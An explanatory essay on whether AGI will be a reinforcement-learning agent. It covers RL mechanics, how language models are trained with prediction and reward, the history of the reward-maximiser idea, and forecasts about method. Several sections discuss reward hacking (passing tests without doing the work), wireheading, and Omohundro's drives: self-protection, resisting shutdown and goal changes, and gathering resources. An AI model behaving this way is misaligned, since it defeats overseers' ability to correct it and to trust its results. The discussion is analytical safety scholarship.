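# Will artificial general intelligence be a reinforcement learning agent or a different kind of system?

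## Reinforcement learning agents, language models and what it means to resemble one

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do roughly the full range of intellectual work humans can. Forecasters who expect AGI disagree about what kind of system it will be. In the 2010s, a common guess was a reinforcement learning (RL) agent, a program that learns to act in ways that earn higher scores, because such programs had mastered Go and chess. The most capable general systems of 2026 grew instead out of language models, which start by learning to predict text. Developers now also train these models with a good deal of reinforcement learning, so the two approaches have partly merged. The question of whether AGI will resemble an RL agent therefore has different meanings, depending on which resemblance matters.

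### The reinforcement learning loop

Reinforcement learning (RL) is training in which a system acts, receives a numerical score called the reward, and then changes so that high-scoring actions become more likely. The designers choose how to compute the reward, and the trained system does not necessarily want it.

*Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024), a book-length survey of the field, describes reinforcement learning as a loop. The agent keeps an internal record of its situation, called the state, and uses it to pick an action. The environment, meaning everything outside the agent, responds with a new observation and a reward. The agent then updates its state and picks again. The rule that turns states into actions is called the policy, and it is now usually a neural network.

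The agent's objective is the return, which adds up all the rewards from now on and counts later ones for less:

G = r₁ + γr₂ + γ²r₃ + ...

Here r₁ is the next reward, r₂ the one after that, and γ (gamma) is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Suppose an agent stands in cell A next to a coin worth 1. It can take the coin, which ends the episode, or walk through cells B, C and D to a chest worth 10. Taking the coin gives a return of 1. Walking gives rewards of 0, 0, 0 and 10, so with γ = 0.9 the return is 0.9³ × 10 = 7.29, and the agent should walk to the chest. With γ = 0.4, the same walk returns only 0.64, so the agent should take the coin. The two returns are equal when γ is about 0.46.

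The discount factor therefore determines how far ahead it is worth looking. Murphy interprets 1 − γ as the chance that the interaction ends at the next step. Under that interpretation, a robot that acts ten times a second with γ = 0.95 has a horizon of about two seconds.

A value function is a learned estimate of the total future reward to expect from a situation. For an agent that always walks to the chest, the correct values with γ = 0.9 are 10 for D, 9 for C, 8.1 for B and 7.29 for A. An agent with these numbers can do well while looking only one step ahead. It can learn them from experience by nudging each estimate towards the reward just received plus the discounted estimate for the next cell:

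V(s) ← V(s) + η[r + γV(s′) − V(s)]

The symbol η stands for the size of the nudge. If every estimate starts at zero and η is 0.5, the first walk changes only D, which rises to 5. On the second walk, C rises to 2.25 because the cell after it now has a positive value. On the third, B rises to about 1. Credit for the chest moves back one cell per walk. This doesn't happen if the agent takes the coin on its first try and keeps repeating what worked, so RL systems must sometimes try options that look worse.

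Many RL systems learn a policy and a value function together, a design called actor-critic. The policy is the actor, which chooses actions, and the value function is the critic, whose estimates are used to judge those choices. If the critic already rates A at 7.29 and the actor takes the coin, the result is 6.29 below the critic's estimate, so training makes coin-taking less likely even though the coin gave a positive reward.

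The last component is the world model, which learns to predict what will happen next, including what follows from an action. A model-based RL agent uses one to compare possible actions before acting. Murphy's practical reason for adding a model is that methods without one may need a great many interactions to find a good policy, and real-world interactions can be expensive. Doina Precup, in *Thoughts on Reinforcement Learning for AI*, distinguishes two uses of the word "planning". In one, the agent looks ahead from its current decision and may change its choice. In the other, it uses the model to revise its value estimates, which then guide later decisions.

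### How developers make a language-model agent

The leading American companies publish little about how they train their models, so outsiders know most about the methods of developers who release their models openly. Murphy reports that people generally believe the closed reasoning models follow similar principles, and an OpenAI executive has confirmed some overlap.

In pretraining, the first stage, the network receives a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words), and training adjusts it to give more probability to the token that came next. Formally, training minimises the average of −log p(next token | all earlier tokens). The Chinese company DeepSeek pretrained the model described in *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) on 45 trillion tokens of text and images, in batches of about 100 million, adjusting the network about 447,000 times. Pretraining uses no reward, and the network's outputs don't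 affect what it sees next. Murphy classes pretraining as behaviour cloning, RL researchers' term for copying recorded actions. Imitative learning is the broader term for learning to do what a human would do by predicting human behaviour.

A pretrained model continues documents, which does not make it a reliable assistant. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) applies the same kind of prediction to a smaller collection of prompts paired with good responses. Other models can write these responses. The openly documented model Tülu 3 used about a million examples at this stage, most of them synthetic and drawn from models such as GPT-4o, according to the textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025). The examples can also include transcripts of agents. *Nanbeige4.2-3B* (2026) describes a small model trained with three steps of SFT, in which agent transcripts rose from 5.7% of the training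 tokens in the first step to 68.9% in the last. The model learned to act like an agent by imitation before it received any reward for doing so.

Training on human preferences usually comes next. Raters see two answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. A second network, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score r such that the probability of a rater preferring answer A to answer B is 1/(1 + e^−(r_A − r_B)). A lead of 2 points thus corresponds to an 88% chance of being preferred. RL then makes high-scoring answers more likely, with a penalty for drifting too far from the model as it was before RL, because the policy can overfit to the reward model.

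In its usual form, this lasts only one step. The prompt is the only state, the answer is the action, and then the episode ends. Murphy points out that this is formally a contextual bandit, the same problem as choosing which advertisement to show on a web page. The set-up does not reward a model for what the user does in later messages.

RL from verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces the reward model with an automatic check, such as whether the final number is right or whether the code passes its tests. *Tulu 3* (2024) introduced the name. In GRPO, DeepSeek's version of the method, the model writes a group of answers to one problem, often about eight, and the checker scores each one 1 or 0. The algorithm then subtracts the group's average from each score and divides by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are correct, those two get +1.73 and the other six get −0.58, and training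 makes the correct answers more likely and the others less likely. If all eight are right or all eight are wrong, the group carries no information, which is one reason developers work hard to match the difficulty of problems to the model. The group average also replaces the critic, which Murphy notes takes twice the time and memory to learn alongside the policy. A large language model trained this way therefore has no learned value function, even during training.

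Developers can skip imitation through supervised fine-tuning (SFT) and apply RL directly to a pretrained model, but *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) warns that this is unstable and produces mixed languages and repetitive loops. DeepSeek did this with R1-Zero in January 2025. Murphy reports excellent results in mathematics and coding and weaker ones in general reasoning, and DeepSeek brought SFT back for its final R1 model. Even R1-Zero did not learn from reward alone, because it began as a pretrained network.

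Turning a chatbot into an agent is partly a matter of ordinary software. A program called a scaffold or harness sends text to the model, finds any commands in the reply, runs them, appends the output and calls the model again. The model can then search files, edit code, run tests and react to the results. RL inside this loop is much closer to textbook RL than preference training is, because rewards arrive late, the environment changes, and some actions are irreversible. In December 2025 Murphy counted only a few papers on training language models this way.

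The scale of reinforcement learning (RL) in language model training has grown quickly. Tülu 3 used about 10,000 prompts for its stage of RL with verifiable rewards. For V4.1-Flash, DeepSeek built automated pipelines in which agents turn public code repositories into training tasks, each with a problem, an environment and a verification system. Its platform had to support millions of isolated environments running at once. DeepSeek reports that scores kept rising as RL continued, and that essentially all of its gains in post-training (everything after pretraining) came from better data and environments, with no new algorithm.

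The order of the stages varies. *What Broke & Why* (2026) finds that training pipelines with different names share a basic sequence of imitation followed by reinforcement, but often repeat it: R1 went through SFT, RL, a second round of SFT on the RL model's own best outputs, and RL again. *GLM-5* (2026) describes using RL first for reasoning and agent skills, and later for human-style alignment. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training separate experts in fields such as mathematics and coding, each by SFT and then RL, before training a single model to match the experts' output probabilities. That final model learned by imitating behaviour that reward had shaped. For current systems, "trained by prediction" and "trained by reward" are therefore better treated as methods that can be combined than as rival categories.

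### Training, construction and behaviour

"Will AGI resemble an RL agent?" combines three questions, about training, construction and behaviour. The training question is whether the system gets its abilities from reward or from prediction. The construction question is whether it has a planner, a value function and a world model, or is one network that emits text. The behaviour question is whether it pursues an outcome by any available means. Choosing actions for their expected future results is called consequentialist planning, a term that implies no ethical theory.

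People often assume that the three answers occur together, probably because they nearly do in AlphaZero, the program DeepMind used to master chess, shogi and Go in 2017.

| System | Training | Construction | Behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaZero | Games against itself, scored as win, draw or loss | Network for policy and value, plus a search through future moves | Pursues a win by any legal move |
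| Chat model | Prediction, then reward for single replies | One network that emits text | Answers and stops |
| Coding agent | Prediction, then reward for replies and for long tasks | The same kind of network in a loop with tools | Works towards a result, such as passing tests, over many steps |

AlphaZero started from random play and saw no human games. Its search found better moves than its network did alone, and training adjusted the network to better match the search's choices and predict the results of games. Even AlphaZero does not perfectly fit the textbook description of an agent. DeepMind supplied the rules of each game, so AlphaZero had no learned world model, though its successor MuZero did. Its only available actions are moves in the game, so it will sacrifice a queen to win but cannot try to distract its opponent.

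The chat model and the coding agent can be the same network. If a developer removes the loop and the tools from a coding agent, what remains is a chat model with the same training and weights. So a model's behaviour depends partly on the software around it and on what a user has asked it to do. The construction column lists only the parts that engineers put in. A large network might also develop something inside its layers that works like a plan or a value estimate, and nobody can rule that out by looking at its architecture.

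Experiments are needed to show whether a coding agent uses *any* available means, but its developers allow for the possibility. DeepSeek's pipeline removes from each task any traces that could give away the solution, and a separate agent checks the task for ways to pass the tests without doing the work. Passing the tests that way is an example of reward hacking, which means getting a high score in a way the designers did not intend.

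Older and simpler programs show even more clearly that these questions are separate. The advertising system in Murphy's example can learn from reward alone, yet it only picks the best advertisement for the current page and does not plan ahead. A* search, a decades-old algorithm that finds the shortest route through a network of points, has had no training, but everything it does is directed at that goal. Steven Byrnes, an AI safety researcher, jokes in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* that A* seems maniacally obsessed with graph traversal. Reward training is therefore neither necessary nor sufficient for the behaviour that worries people.

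### Who expects what

The main positions focus on different questions. Silver and Sutton argue mostly about how a system is trained, LeCun about how it is built, and Bengio and Drexler about how it behaves, so some of them could be right at the same time.

David Silver, who led the work on AlphaZero, and Richard Sutton, who co-wrote the standard RL textbook, expect the next large advances to come from agents that learn mainly from their own experience. They think human data will matter less and less, and that rewards should come from measurable effects in the world.

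Byrnes also expects a new RL paradigm, and he fears it. His "brain-like AGI" is roughly an actor-critic, model-based RL agent. He argues that a superintelligent agent of this type, one far beyond humans in nearly all intellectual work, would be ruthless unless someone invents a way to prevent it.

Many people at the companies that build language models expect progress to come from more pretraining, more RL on longer tasks and better memory, with no change of paradigm. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, wrote in 2024 that powerful AI would probably be similar in form to today's language models.

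Yann LeCun, formerly chief AI scientist at Meta, thinks text prediction will not lead to human-level intelligence. He proposes a system that learns a world model largely by observation and plans by searching for actions whose predicted results satisfy built-in objectives. RL would play only a small part.

Yoshua Bengio and Eric Drexler hold that very capable AI does not have to be an agent. Bengio proposes a "Scientist AI" that explains observations and estimates probabilities without having goals of its own. Drexler has described general capability as a collection of bounded services that people use for particular tasks.

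## Whether the reward-maximising agent came from science fiction or from AI research

Several of the positions above, Byrnes's most of all, involve an AI that picks whatever actions get it the most of something. The idea of an agent that maximises a number came from economics and statistics, and in the 2010s it also described the most impressive AI programs fairly well. Critics of AI safety research have long complained that the picture comes from novels and films. They are partly right, because storytellers wrote about machines taking over the world well before researchers did.

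### Good, Omohundro and Bostrom

The idea of runaway self-improvement comes mainly from I. J. Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking. Good (1959), in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, reasoned that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow. He thought this might lead to utopia or to the extermination of the human race, and that the important thing was to give the machines the aim of serving human beings.

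Good (1962), in *The Social Implications of Artificial Intelligence*, suggested training an intelligent machine much like a baby. A teacher would demonstrate things and give positive and negative reinforcement, then later add conversation, again with reinforcement. Good drew on research of the day, citing programs that already used reinforcement, such as Arthur Samuel's draughts player, and Frank Rosenblatt's papers on the Perceptron, an early neural network. He planned to start with a machine about as clever as a small lizard and spend more money until it matched a baby, then a baby Newton. He guessed the date would be 1978.

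The famous statement came three years later, in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Designing machines is one of those activities, so the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people needed to make, provided it was docile enough to tell them how to control it. Good found it curious that so few people outside science fiction made this point, and added that it is "sometimes worthwhile to take science fiction seriously". The paper also discusses a story in which a machine refuses to design a better one because it would lose its own job. Good treats this as an engineering difficulty that the machine could get around by acquiring new equipment and improving itself bit by bit.

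Good admitted to reading science fiction, but the design in his paper owes little to it. He expected a very large artificial neural network that would learn from experience by reinforcement, "in much the same manner as a child learns". It would need great facility with ordinary language so that its instructor could teach it quickly. That is closer to a language model with some reward training than to AlphaZero, though Good also thought that tiny radio transmitters might connect the artificial neurons. In his account a teacher applies reinforcement to the machine, and he doesn't suggest that the machine would want it. The paper does mention maximising expected utility, but as a rule for rational perception, and Good immediately adds that the effort of thinking has to be counted too.

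The maximiser in the strict sense first appeared in Steve Omohundro's paper *The Basic AI Drives* (2008). Omohundro, a computer scientist, started from a result in economics. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern had shown that anyone whose choices obey a few rules of consistency acts as if maximising the average value of a number called utility. Omohundro argued that a self-improving AI would find that its own inconsistencies worked against its goals and remove them, so it would end up as a maximiser whatever its original design. It would then tend to protect itself, gather resources and resist changes to its goals, because all of these help with almost any goal. His example was a chess-playing robot, which would tend to resist being switched off even if nobody gave it an instinct for survival, because it can't win games while it is off.

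In this argument, utility is a score for states of the world, such as the number of games won, while reward is a signal that the system receives. Omohundro distinguished the two and expected an advanced AI to do the same, protecting itself against what he called counterfeit utility. One example came from Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat, in which a rule earned a high rating by putting its own name on other rules' discoveries. For Omohundro, an AI that seized its own reward signal would be malfunctioning.

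The philosopher Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014) adopted Omohundro's drives and added that high intelligence is compatible with almost any final goal. The book discusses RL fairly briefly, as one of several ways people might try to give an AI good values. Bostrom described programs that gradually build up an evaluation function, with backgammon as the example, and wrote that such an agent's final goal "remains constant: to maximize future reward". Once the agent understood the world well enough, it would probably take control of the reward signal, which Bostrom called wireheading. This is the reward-maximising agent in the strict sense, but Bostrom used it to warn against a technique, and the same book treats brain emulation as a serious route to superintelligence.

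### Cegłowski's charge

Maciej Cegłowski, a web developer, attacked Bostrom's argument at a conference in Zagreb in October 2016, in a talk available on Idle Words as *Superintelligence* (2016). Cegłowski called the computer that takes over the world "a staple scifi trope", but granted that enough people believed in the scenario to deserve an answer. The talk lists six premises that the argument needs:

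- Thinking minds exist.
- The brain is ordinary matter, so electronics could in principle copy it.
- Minds far smarter than ours are possible.
- Hardware can still get much smaller and faster.
- An electronic mind would learn and redesign itself at electronic speed.
- An AI with any goals at all would want to improve itself.

None of these premises is about reward or how people would train the machine. The last comes closest, but it is Omohundro's point about drives, which applies to any system with goals. Cegłowski was arguing against claims about takeover and self-improvement, so accepting or rejecting his argument doesn't settle whether AGI will be an RL agent.

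The idea of machines taking over did appear first in fiction. In Fredric Brown's one-page story *Answer* (1954), all the giant computers in the universe are joined into one machine. Someone asks it whether there is a God. It replies that there is now, and kills the man who lunges for the switch. Scientific American's *Will Artificial Intelligence Surpass Our Own?* notes how closely the story's foreboding matches current worries. Vernor Vinge, a computer scientist and novelist, suggested in *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993) that science-fiction writers were perhaps the first to feel the concrete impact of I. J. Good's idea of an intelligence explosion. Researchers also influenced fiction, as when Good advised Stanley Kubrick on *2001: A Space Odyssey*.

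Cegłowski's remedy was better science fiction. In a passage reproduced on the blog (Roughly) Daily, Cegłowski describes a feedback loop between how intelligent people imagine a godlike intelligence would behave and how they choose to behave themselves. Cegłowski recommends Stanisław Lem and the Strugatsky brothers, who in Cegłowski's view understood the limits of utopia as Western writers, except Kubrick, rarely did. Farrell (2016), in *Frankenstein’s Children*, liked the talk but thought this part flatly wrong, and listed Ursula Le Guin, Philip K. Dick, J. G. Ballard and Octavia Butler among many who wrote about exactly those limits. Lem's views also fit awkwardly with Cegłowski's argument. According to Brown (2026), in *Stanislaw Lem foresaw how machine intelligence would develop*, Lem was convinced in the 1960s that people would evolve machine intelligence instead of designing it, and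 that it might be profoundly alien to us. Science fiction this varied can't by itself explain why safety researchers settled on a maximiser.

A better explanation appears in *Response to Cegłowski on superintelligence* (2017), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a group that had studied idealised agents for years. One of the 22 objections it addresses is that an AI might be as unambitious as Cegłowski's brilliant roommate, who lay around playing World of Warcraft. MIRI agrees that humans aren't maximisers and that engineers may be able to build AI with limited aims. But it warns that "maximization is easier to specify than laziness", and points out that game theory, economics and AI all rest on the mathematics of an agent that maximises a utility function.

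This explains the picture of a reward-maximising agent well, and it also supports a stronger criticism than the one about films. Mathematicians like maximisers because the equations are clean, but companies may not build the agent that is easy to write down.

### The charge in Byrnes's dialogue

The imaginary optimist in Byrnes's *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* makes the accusation more precisely than Cegłowski did. The optimist argues that the only minds anyone has met outside fiction are humans and language models, and almost none of them are ruthless. On this view, anyone who calls ruthlessness the "default" holds an unprecedented sci-fi belief and is shifting the burden of proof onto everyone else.

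Byrnes replies that the belief comes from practice. Byrnes expects anyone who built RL agents or planning programs in the 2010s to report that the ones that worked behaved ruthlessly unless somebody took deliberate steps to stop them. Byrnes cites a 2020 DeepMind article that collects examples. In one, researchers wanted a robot arm to stack a red block on a blue one and rewarded it for the height of the red block's underside, but the system turned the red block upside down instead.

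This is convincing evidence that the reward-maximising agent came from AI research, because engineers repeatedly saw this behaviour in systems they had built for other reasons. It is much weaker evidence about superintelligence. A program that flips a block has found a gap in a badly written score, but it has not deceived anyone or considered doing so. Concluding that a more capable system would do so requires an argument about what greater ability would add.

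A 2023 post, *Current AIs Provide Nearly No Data Relevant to AGI Alignment*, traces the fear to another source, the example of humans, who steer the world towards their goals, deceive each other, and have fought bitterly over small differences in values. On this account, the worry is about a system with more of these same abilities and has little to do with current programs. The post concludes that if language models don't plot, this shows only that they aren't yet the feared kind of system. Critics in the discussion thought this went too far. One objected that language-model agents might become very powerful while doing all their planning in readable text, and put the chance of AI that can automate research but can't plan silently at around 15%. Another problem is that if every harmless system counts as the wrong kind, no observation of a current AI can count against the theory.

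More recent versions of the case rely on none of these origins, and readers can check the reasons they give without knowing where the idea came from. *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022) lists the reasons people give for expecting goal-directed AI, then looks for weaknesses in them. The reasons are that goal-directed behaviour is worth money, that training may produce it by accident, and that a system with some goals may become more consistent in pursuing them.

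An idea's source is a poor guide to its truth. Robert Goddard, who built the first liquid-fuelled rocket, became interested in space after reading H. G. Wells's *The War of the Worlds*. The novel contains space travel, which proved possible, and Martians, which don't exist, so knowing that an idea came from it doesn't show whether the idea is right. MIRI makes a similar point with the Wright brothers. Many people before them wrongly believed they could fly, but someone who bet against the Wrights for that reason, without looking at the engineering, would have lost.

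The idea's origin does affect how much its supporters' agreement counts as evidence. If a hundred researchers believe in dangerous maximisers because they all saw the same films, their agreement counts for about as much as one person's opinion. Cegłowski's charge is therefore a reason to discount the endorsements of famous scientists and billionaires, and to look at the arguments directly.

### Turner's charge about the word "reward"

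Alex Turner, an AI safety researcher, has made a different complaint. *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* (Turner, 2024) argues that theorists misread a technical term. They saw that RL uses something called "reward" and concluded that it produces agents that want reward. Turner admits to having made the same mistake, and says that because of this "meme", Turner spent thousands of hours proving theorems about power-seeking.

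The complaint is easiest to follow in one of the simplest RL methods, REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992. After the system tries an action a in situation s, training changes the network's parameters θ by

Δθ = η · R · ∇ log π(a | s)

The last factor is the direction that makes the chosen action more likely under the policy π, and η is a small step size. R is the reward. A reward of 2 moves the parameters twice as far as a reward of 1, and a reward of −1 moves them the opposite way. R therefore works as a multiplier on a change to the network. The network needn't receive R as an input or contain any representation of it. If Williams had called R the "step multiplier", fewer readers would have pictured an animal working for treats. (Whether trained systems end up pursuing reward anyway is a question for experiments, which a later section takes up.)

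Some participants in the discussion disagreed with Turner's history. One reply pointed out that Bostrom's passage was explicitly about algorithms that build up an evaluation function, as backgammon programs did. REINFORCE isn't one of them. Another noted that the most exciting results of the mid-2010s came from DeepMind's Atari-playing DQN and from AlphaGo and its successors, and that many people expected future AI to use model-based RL. Such systems contain a part that searches for actions that score highly on some learned objective, so it was reasonable to think of AGI as something that explicitly optimises reward. The same participant conceded that this guess had turned out wrong so far, since nearly all developers of today's leading language models train them with relatives of REINFORCE.

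In the same reply, the participant gave a second reason for the focus on ideal agents. Researchers at MIRI thought they would be badly confused about AI if they couldn't even reason about an optimal agent, so they wanted to solve that case first. Perfect solutions are also often easier to analyse than imperfect ones. This focus makes it easy to go from "training selects for a high score" to "the trained system is the best possible scorer", and the participant thought many people had done so without noticing.

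Turner is right that reward-seeking doesn't follow from the definition of RL, but the replies show that the theorists were describing the leading systems of their time and weren't simply fooled by a word. One participant in the discussion of *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong* also grants the practical worry: "You train for agency, you might well get agency". Turner has a related fear, that people will use software to turn a harmless model into an agent.

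### From Atari to language models, and back to reward

How good a description was it? The game-playing systems that everyone had in mind were less alike than the label "RL agent" suggests.

| System | Main result | Learned from human games? | Looked ahead before acting? |
|---|---|---|---|
| DQN | Atari, 2013–2015 | No | No |
| AlphaGo | Go, 2016 | Yes | Yes |
| AlphaZero | Chess, shogi and Go, 2017 | No | Yes |
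| MuZero | Board games and Atari, 2019 | No | Yes, with a learned world model |
| OpenAI Five | Dota 2, 2019 | No | No |
| AlphaStar | StarCraft II, 2019 | Yes | No |

DQN learned from screen pixels and the game score. In DeepMind's February 2015 paper, the same design and settings reached at least three-quarters of a professional tester's score on 29 of 49 games. At each step, DQN chose the action with the highest estimated future reward, almost exactly as Bostrom had described. It scored zero on Montezuma's Revenge, where a player has to do many things right before scoring any points.

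AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, one of the world's best Go players, by four games to one in March 2016. It had first learned to predict the moves of human experts and then improved by playing against itself. AlphaZero learned without human games the following year, and MuZero later learned without being given the rules either. MuZero matched AlphaZero at the board games and set a new record on Atari games. MuZero is the only one of the six systems that fits the full description of a model-based RL agent.

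Dota 2 and StarCraft II are harder in some respects, because players can't see the whole map and a game takes thousands of decisions. OpenAI Five beat the reigning Dota 2 world champions in April 2019, after ten months of training and with a restricted choice of characters. AlphaStar, which was first trained on recordings of human games, reached Grandmaster level in StarCraft II that autumn, above 99.8% of ranked human players. Both systems used a neural network to choose actions from the information available in the game, without searching through possible futures. So by 2019, before language models became dominant, some of the strongest agents had already moved away from the explicit maximiser.

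Yann LeCun had doubted this direction from early on. In December 2016, nine months after AlphaGo's victory, he told the main machine-learning conference that if intelligence is a cake, prediction without labels is the bulk of the cake, learning from labelled examples is the icing, and RL is the cherry. His reason was how much information each kind of training provides. A reward arrives occasionally and carries a few bits, whereas a system that predicts missing parts of its input gets millions of bits from a single example, such as a video clip.

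GPT-3 seemed to support LeCun's view in 2020, although it learned from text, which was not the kind of data he was betting on. OpenAI had trained it only to predict the next token, but with a few examples in the prompt it could translate, answer questions and do simple arithmetic, while a program that had mastered StarCraft could do nothing else. In 2022, even DeepMind tried an alternative to RL with Gato, a single network that learned 604 tasks by imitation, in many cases by copying recordings of specialised RL agents.

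RL remained in use, however. PPO, the algorithm behind OpenAI Five, is a refinement of REINFORCE, and OpenAI used it again in 2022 to train InstructGPT, the forerunner of ChatGPT, on human preferences. Reward played a larger role in training OpenAI's o1 (September 2024) and DeepSeek-R1 (January 2025), which learned to reason at length before answering.

The share of computing power that goes to RL roughly indicates how far this has gone. OpenAI reported that the RL stage of its largest InstructGPT model took 60 petaflop/s-days, about 1.6% of the 3,640 used to pretrain GPT-3. DeepSeek put the whole R1 project at 147,000 GPU-hours, around 5% of the total for the underlying model. In December 2025, it reported that post-training DeepSeek-V3.2 had taken more than 10% as much compute as pretraining. A chart xAI showed at the launch of Grok 4 in July 2025 put compute for RL and pretraining at about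 the same level. In February 2026, Cursor, which makes a code editor, said that post-training its Composer 1.5 model had used more compute than pretraining the base model.

These figures aren't strictly comparable, because some measure arithmetic operations and others measure hours or money, and "post-training" includes some imitation. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google publish no such shares for their current models. Even so, the share has clearly risen, from a percent or two in 2022 to parity or more in at least a couple of cases.

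Compute is also a bad measure of how much a model learns from reward. A pass-or-fail reward carries at most one bit, even if the model wrote thousands of tokens to earn it, whereas pretraining corrects the model at every token. LeCun's arithmetic therefore still holds even where reinforcement learning uses as much compute as pretraining. But it doesn't settle which stage matters more for ability, since one well-chosen bit can improve a model more than many predictable ones.

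### Forecasts about method

Surveys of AI researchers usually cover when AGI will arrive, and rarely what kind of system it will be. An exception is a survey from 2012 and 2013, in which Vincent Müller and Bostrom asked 170 people, mostly AI researchers and theorists, which approaches might contribute most to human-level machine intelligence. Respondents could pick several, and 48% picked cognitive science, the most popular choice, while 40% picked artificial neural networks. Reinforcement learning wasn't among the options, although DeepMind published its first Atari results in 2013.

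The best-known recent figure comes from the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence (AAAI), a large scientific society, which surveyed 475 people for its 2025 presidential panel report. About two-thirds of them were from universities. In the survey, 76% thought "scaling up current AI approaches" was "unlikely" or "very unlikely" to yield AGI.

Critics of language models often quote that number, and it is some evidence that experts see something missing. But it doesn't support any particular replacement, since LeCun, Byrnes and Sutton could all have ticked "very unlikely" for incompatible reasons. The wording is also vague about what counts as a current approach, so someone who thought language models needed much more RL, or some form of lasting memory, could reasonably have answered either way. The report came out in March 2025, only six months after o1, when "current approaches"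 included much less reward training than they would now.

Forecasters have also underestimated these methods before. In 2021 Jacob Steinhardt, a machine-learning researcher at Berkeley, organised a contest to predict scores on several AI benchmarks. Forecasters expected the best score on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems, to be about 13% in mid-2022. The best score was about 50%, achieved by Google's language model Minerva. This is a reason to be more cautious about predicting that the present approach will soon stall. But the contest was about test scores, and a method can beat every such forecast for several years and still lack something that AGI needs.

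Scott Alexander, who writes the blog Astral Codex Ten, argues in *New Paradigms Won't Save You* (2026) that the need for a new method would be little comfort. He lists the discoveries that led to today's models: neural networks in the 1950s, the multilayer perceptron in 1967, modern deep learning in 2010, the transformer in 2017, training on human feedback in 2022 and chains of reasoning in 2024. In his view, AGI will very likely use neural networks, since the brain is one, and probably deep learning. Sceptics such as LeCun usually think the field went wrong with language models. So if language models can't become AGI, it may take one more discovery on the scale of the transformer or, at worst, modern deep learning.

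To estimate the wait, Alexander uses Lindy's Law, a rule of thumb by which something that has lasted t years will probably last about t more. Nine years have passed since the transformer, so the middle estimate for the next comparable discovery is nine years from now, and sixteen for one on the scale of deep learning. The chance of a much earlier arrival is substantial. A simple formula that reproduces Alexander's numbers gives the probability of waiting longer than y years as

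P(wait > y) = t / (t + y)

With t = 9, the chance of waiting more than three years is 9/12, or 75%, so the chance of an earlier discovery is 25%. For deep learning, with t = 16, the chance reaches 25% at a little over five years. Alexander concludes that even a believer in new paradigms should assign a 25% chance to getting one within three to five years, which is about as soon as many language model enthusiasts expect AGI.

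Alexander treats Lindy's Law as an upper limit on the delay for two reasons. Later discoveries may take longer because the easy ones come first, but the number of researchers has also grown very fast and AI has begun to help them. He also argues that most of the five years between the transformer and ChatGPT went into building up computing power that now exists.

However, the formula also gives a 25% chance that the next discovery on the scale of the transformer takes more than 27 years. Applying it to AGI also assumes that a single discovery is enough. With t = 9, the chance of one such discovery within five years is about 36%. If AGI needs two in succession, each with the same odds, the chance of getting both in that time falls to about 8%. In 1976, nine years after the multilayer perceptron, the rule would have suggested a wait of about nine years, but the next entry on Alexander's own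 list came 34 years later.

One commenter on Byrnes's *Foom and Doom 1* argues from the price of experiments. A training run that uses about as much computation as a human brain does in a lifetime costs roughly $200,000 and should cost about $30,000 in five years, so many people will be able to test new ideas at that scale. The commenter thinks such considerations shouldn't by themselves push anyone above about 25% for AGI within ten years, though having language models to build on raises the figure. Alexander's rule gives 53% for a new discovery on the scale of the transformer over the same period. The two numbers are compatible if much work remains after a new paradigm is discovered, but that is the stage where Alexander is most optimistic about speed. Alexander expects laboratories that stop making progress to spend a few months trying proposals they already have, then continue from where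 they stopped. Whether a new system could build on the progress of language models in this way depends on what kind of system it is.

Alexander's list also contains only the ancestors of language models, because Alexander wrote it with hindsight. It omits DQN and AlphaGo, which someone writing the list in 2017 would almost certainly have included. That person might also have left out the transformer, which was then a new design for translation software. The leading candidate for how to build AGI has changed roughly every five years since 2012, which is a fair reason to doubt that the present combination is final. But each change kept much of what came before. Deep RL used deep learning, and developers of language models adopted PPO from work on game-playing systems. Given that record, a successor that dropped either prediction or reward entirely would be unusual.

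## Formal arguments that general intelligence must maximise reward

Past methods can't show what kind of system AGI will be, so some theorists have looked for an answer that holds whatever method developers use. If every sufficiently intelligent system had to maximise reward, it wouldn't matter much whether AGI grew out of DQN or GPT-3. Theorists have proved real theorems in this area, but there are usually problems with the assumptions or with applying the results to a machine someone could build.

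### AIXI, the ideal reinforcement learner

Marcus Hutter, a computer scientist, proposed a mathematical ideal of intelligence called AIXI. Hutter (2012), in *One Decade of Universal Artificial Intelligence*, writes it in one line. At step k of a life that lasts m steps, AIXI takes the action

aₖ = arg max(aₖ) Σ(oₖrₖ) … max(aₘ) Σ(oₘrₘ) [rₖ + … + rₘ] Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))

The a's are actions, the o's observations and the r's rewards. The formula is easiest to read from the right:

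- **Σ(q) 2^(−ℓ(q))** covers every computer program q that could be running the world, meaning every program that turns the agent's actions into exactly the observations and rewards in question. A program of ℓ bits gets a weight of 2^(−ℓ), so simple worlds count for more.
- **[rₖ + … + rₘ]** is the total reward from now until the end of the agent's life.
- **The alternating max and Σ** are a plan. For each action, AIXI averages over everything that might happen next, assumes that it will then take the best action available, averages again, and so on to step m.

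Suppose AIXI has pressed a green button three times and received a reward of 1 each time. A 10-bit program in which the button always gives this reward fits the history, and so does a 15-bit program in which only the first three presses are rewarded. The shorter program gets 2⁵ = 32 times the weight. If these were the only candidates, AIXI would put the chance of another reward at 32/33, or about 97%. AIXI learns by eliminating programs that contradict its history, so one press without a reward would rule out the shorter program permanently.

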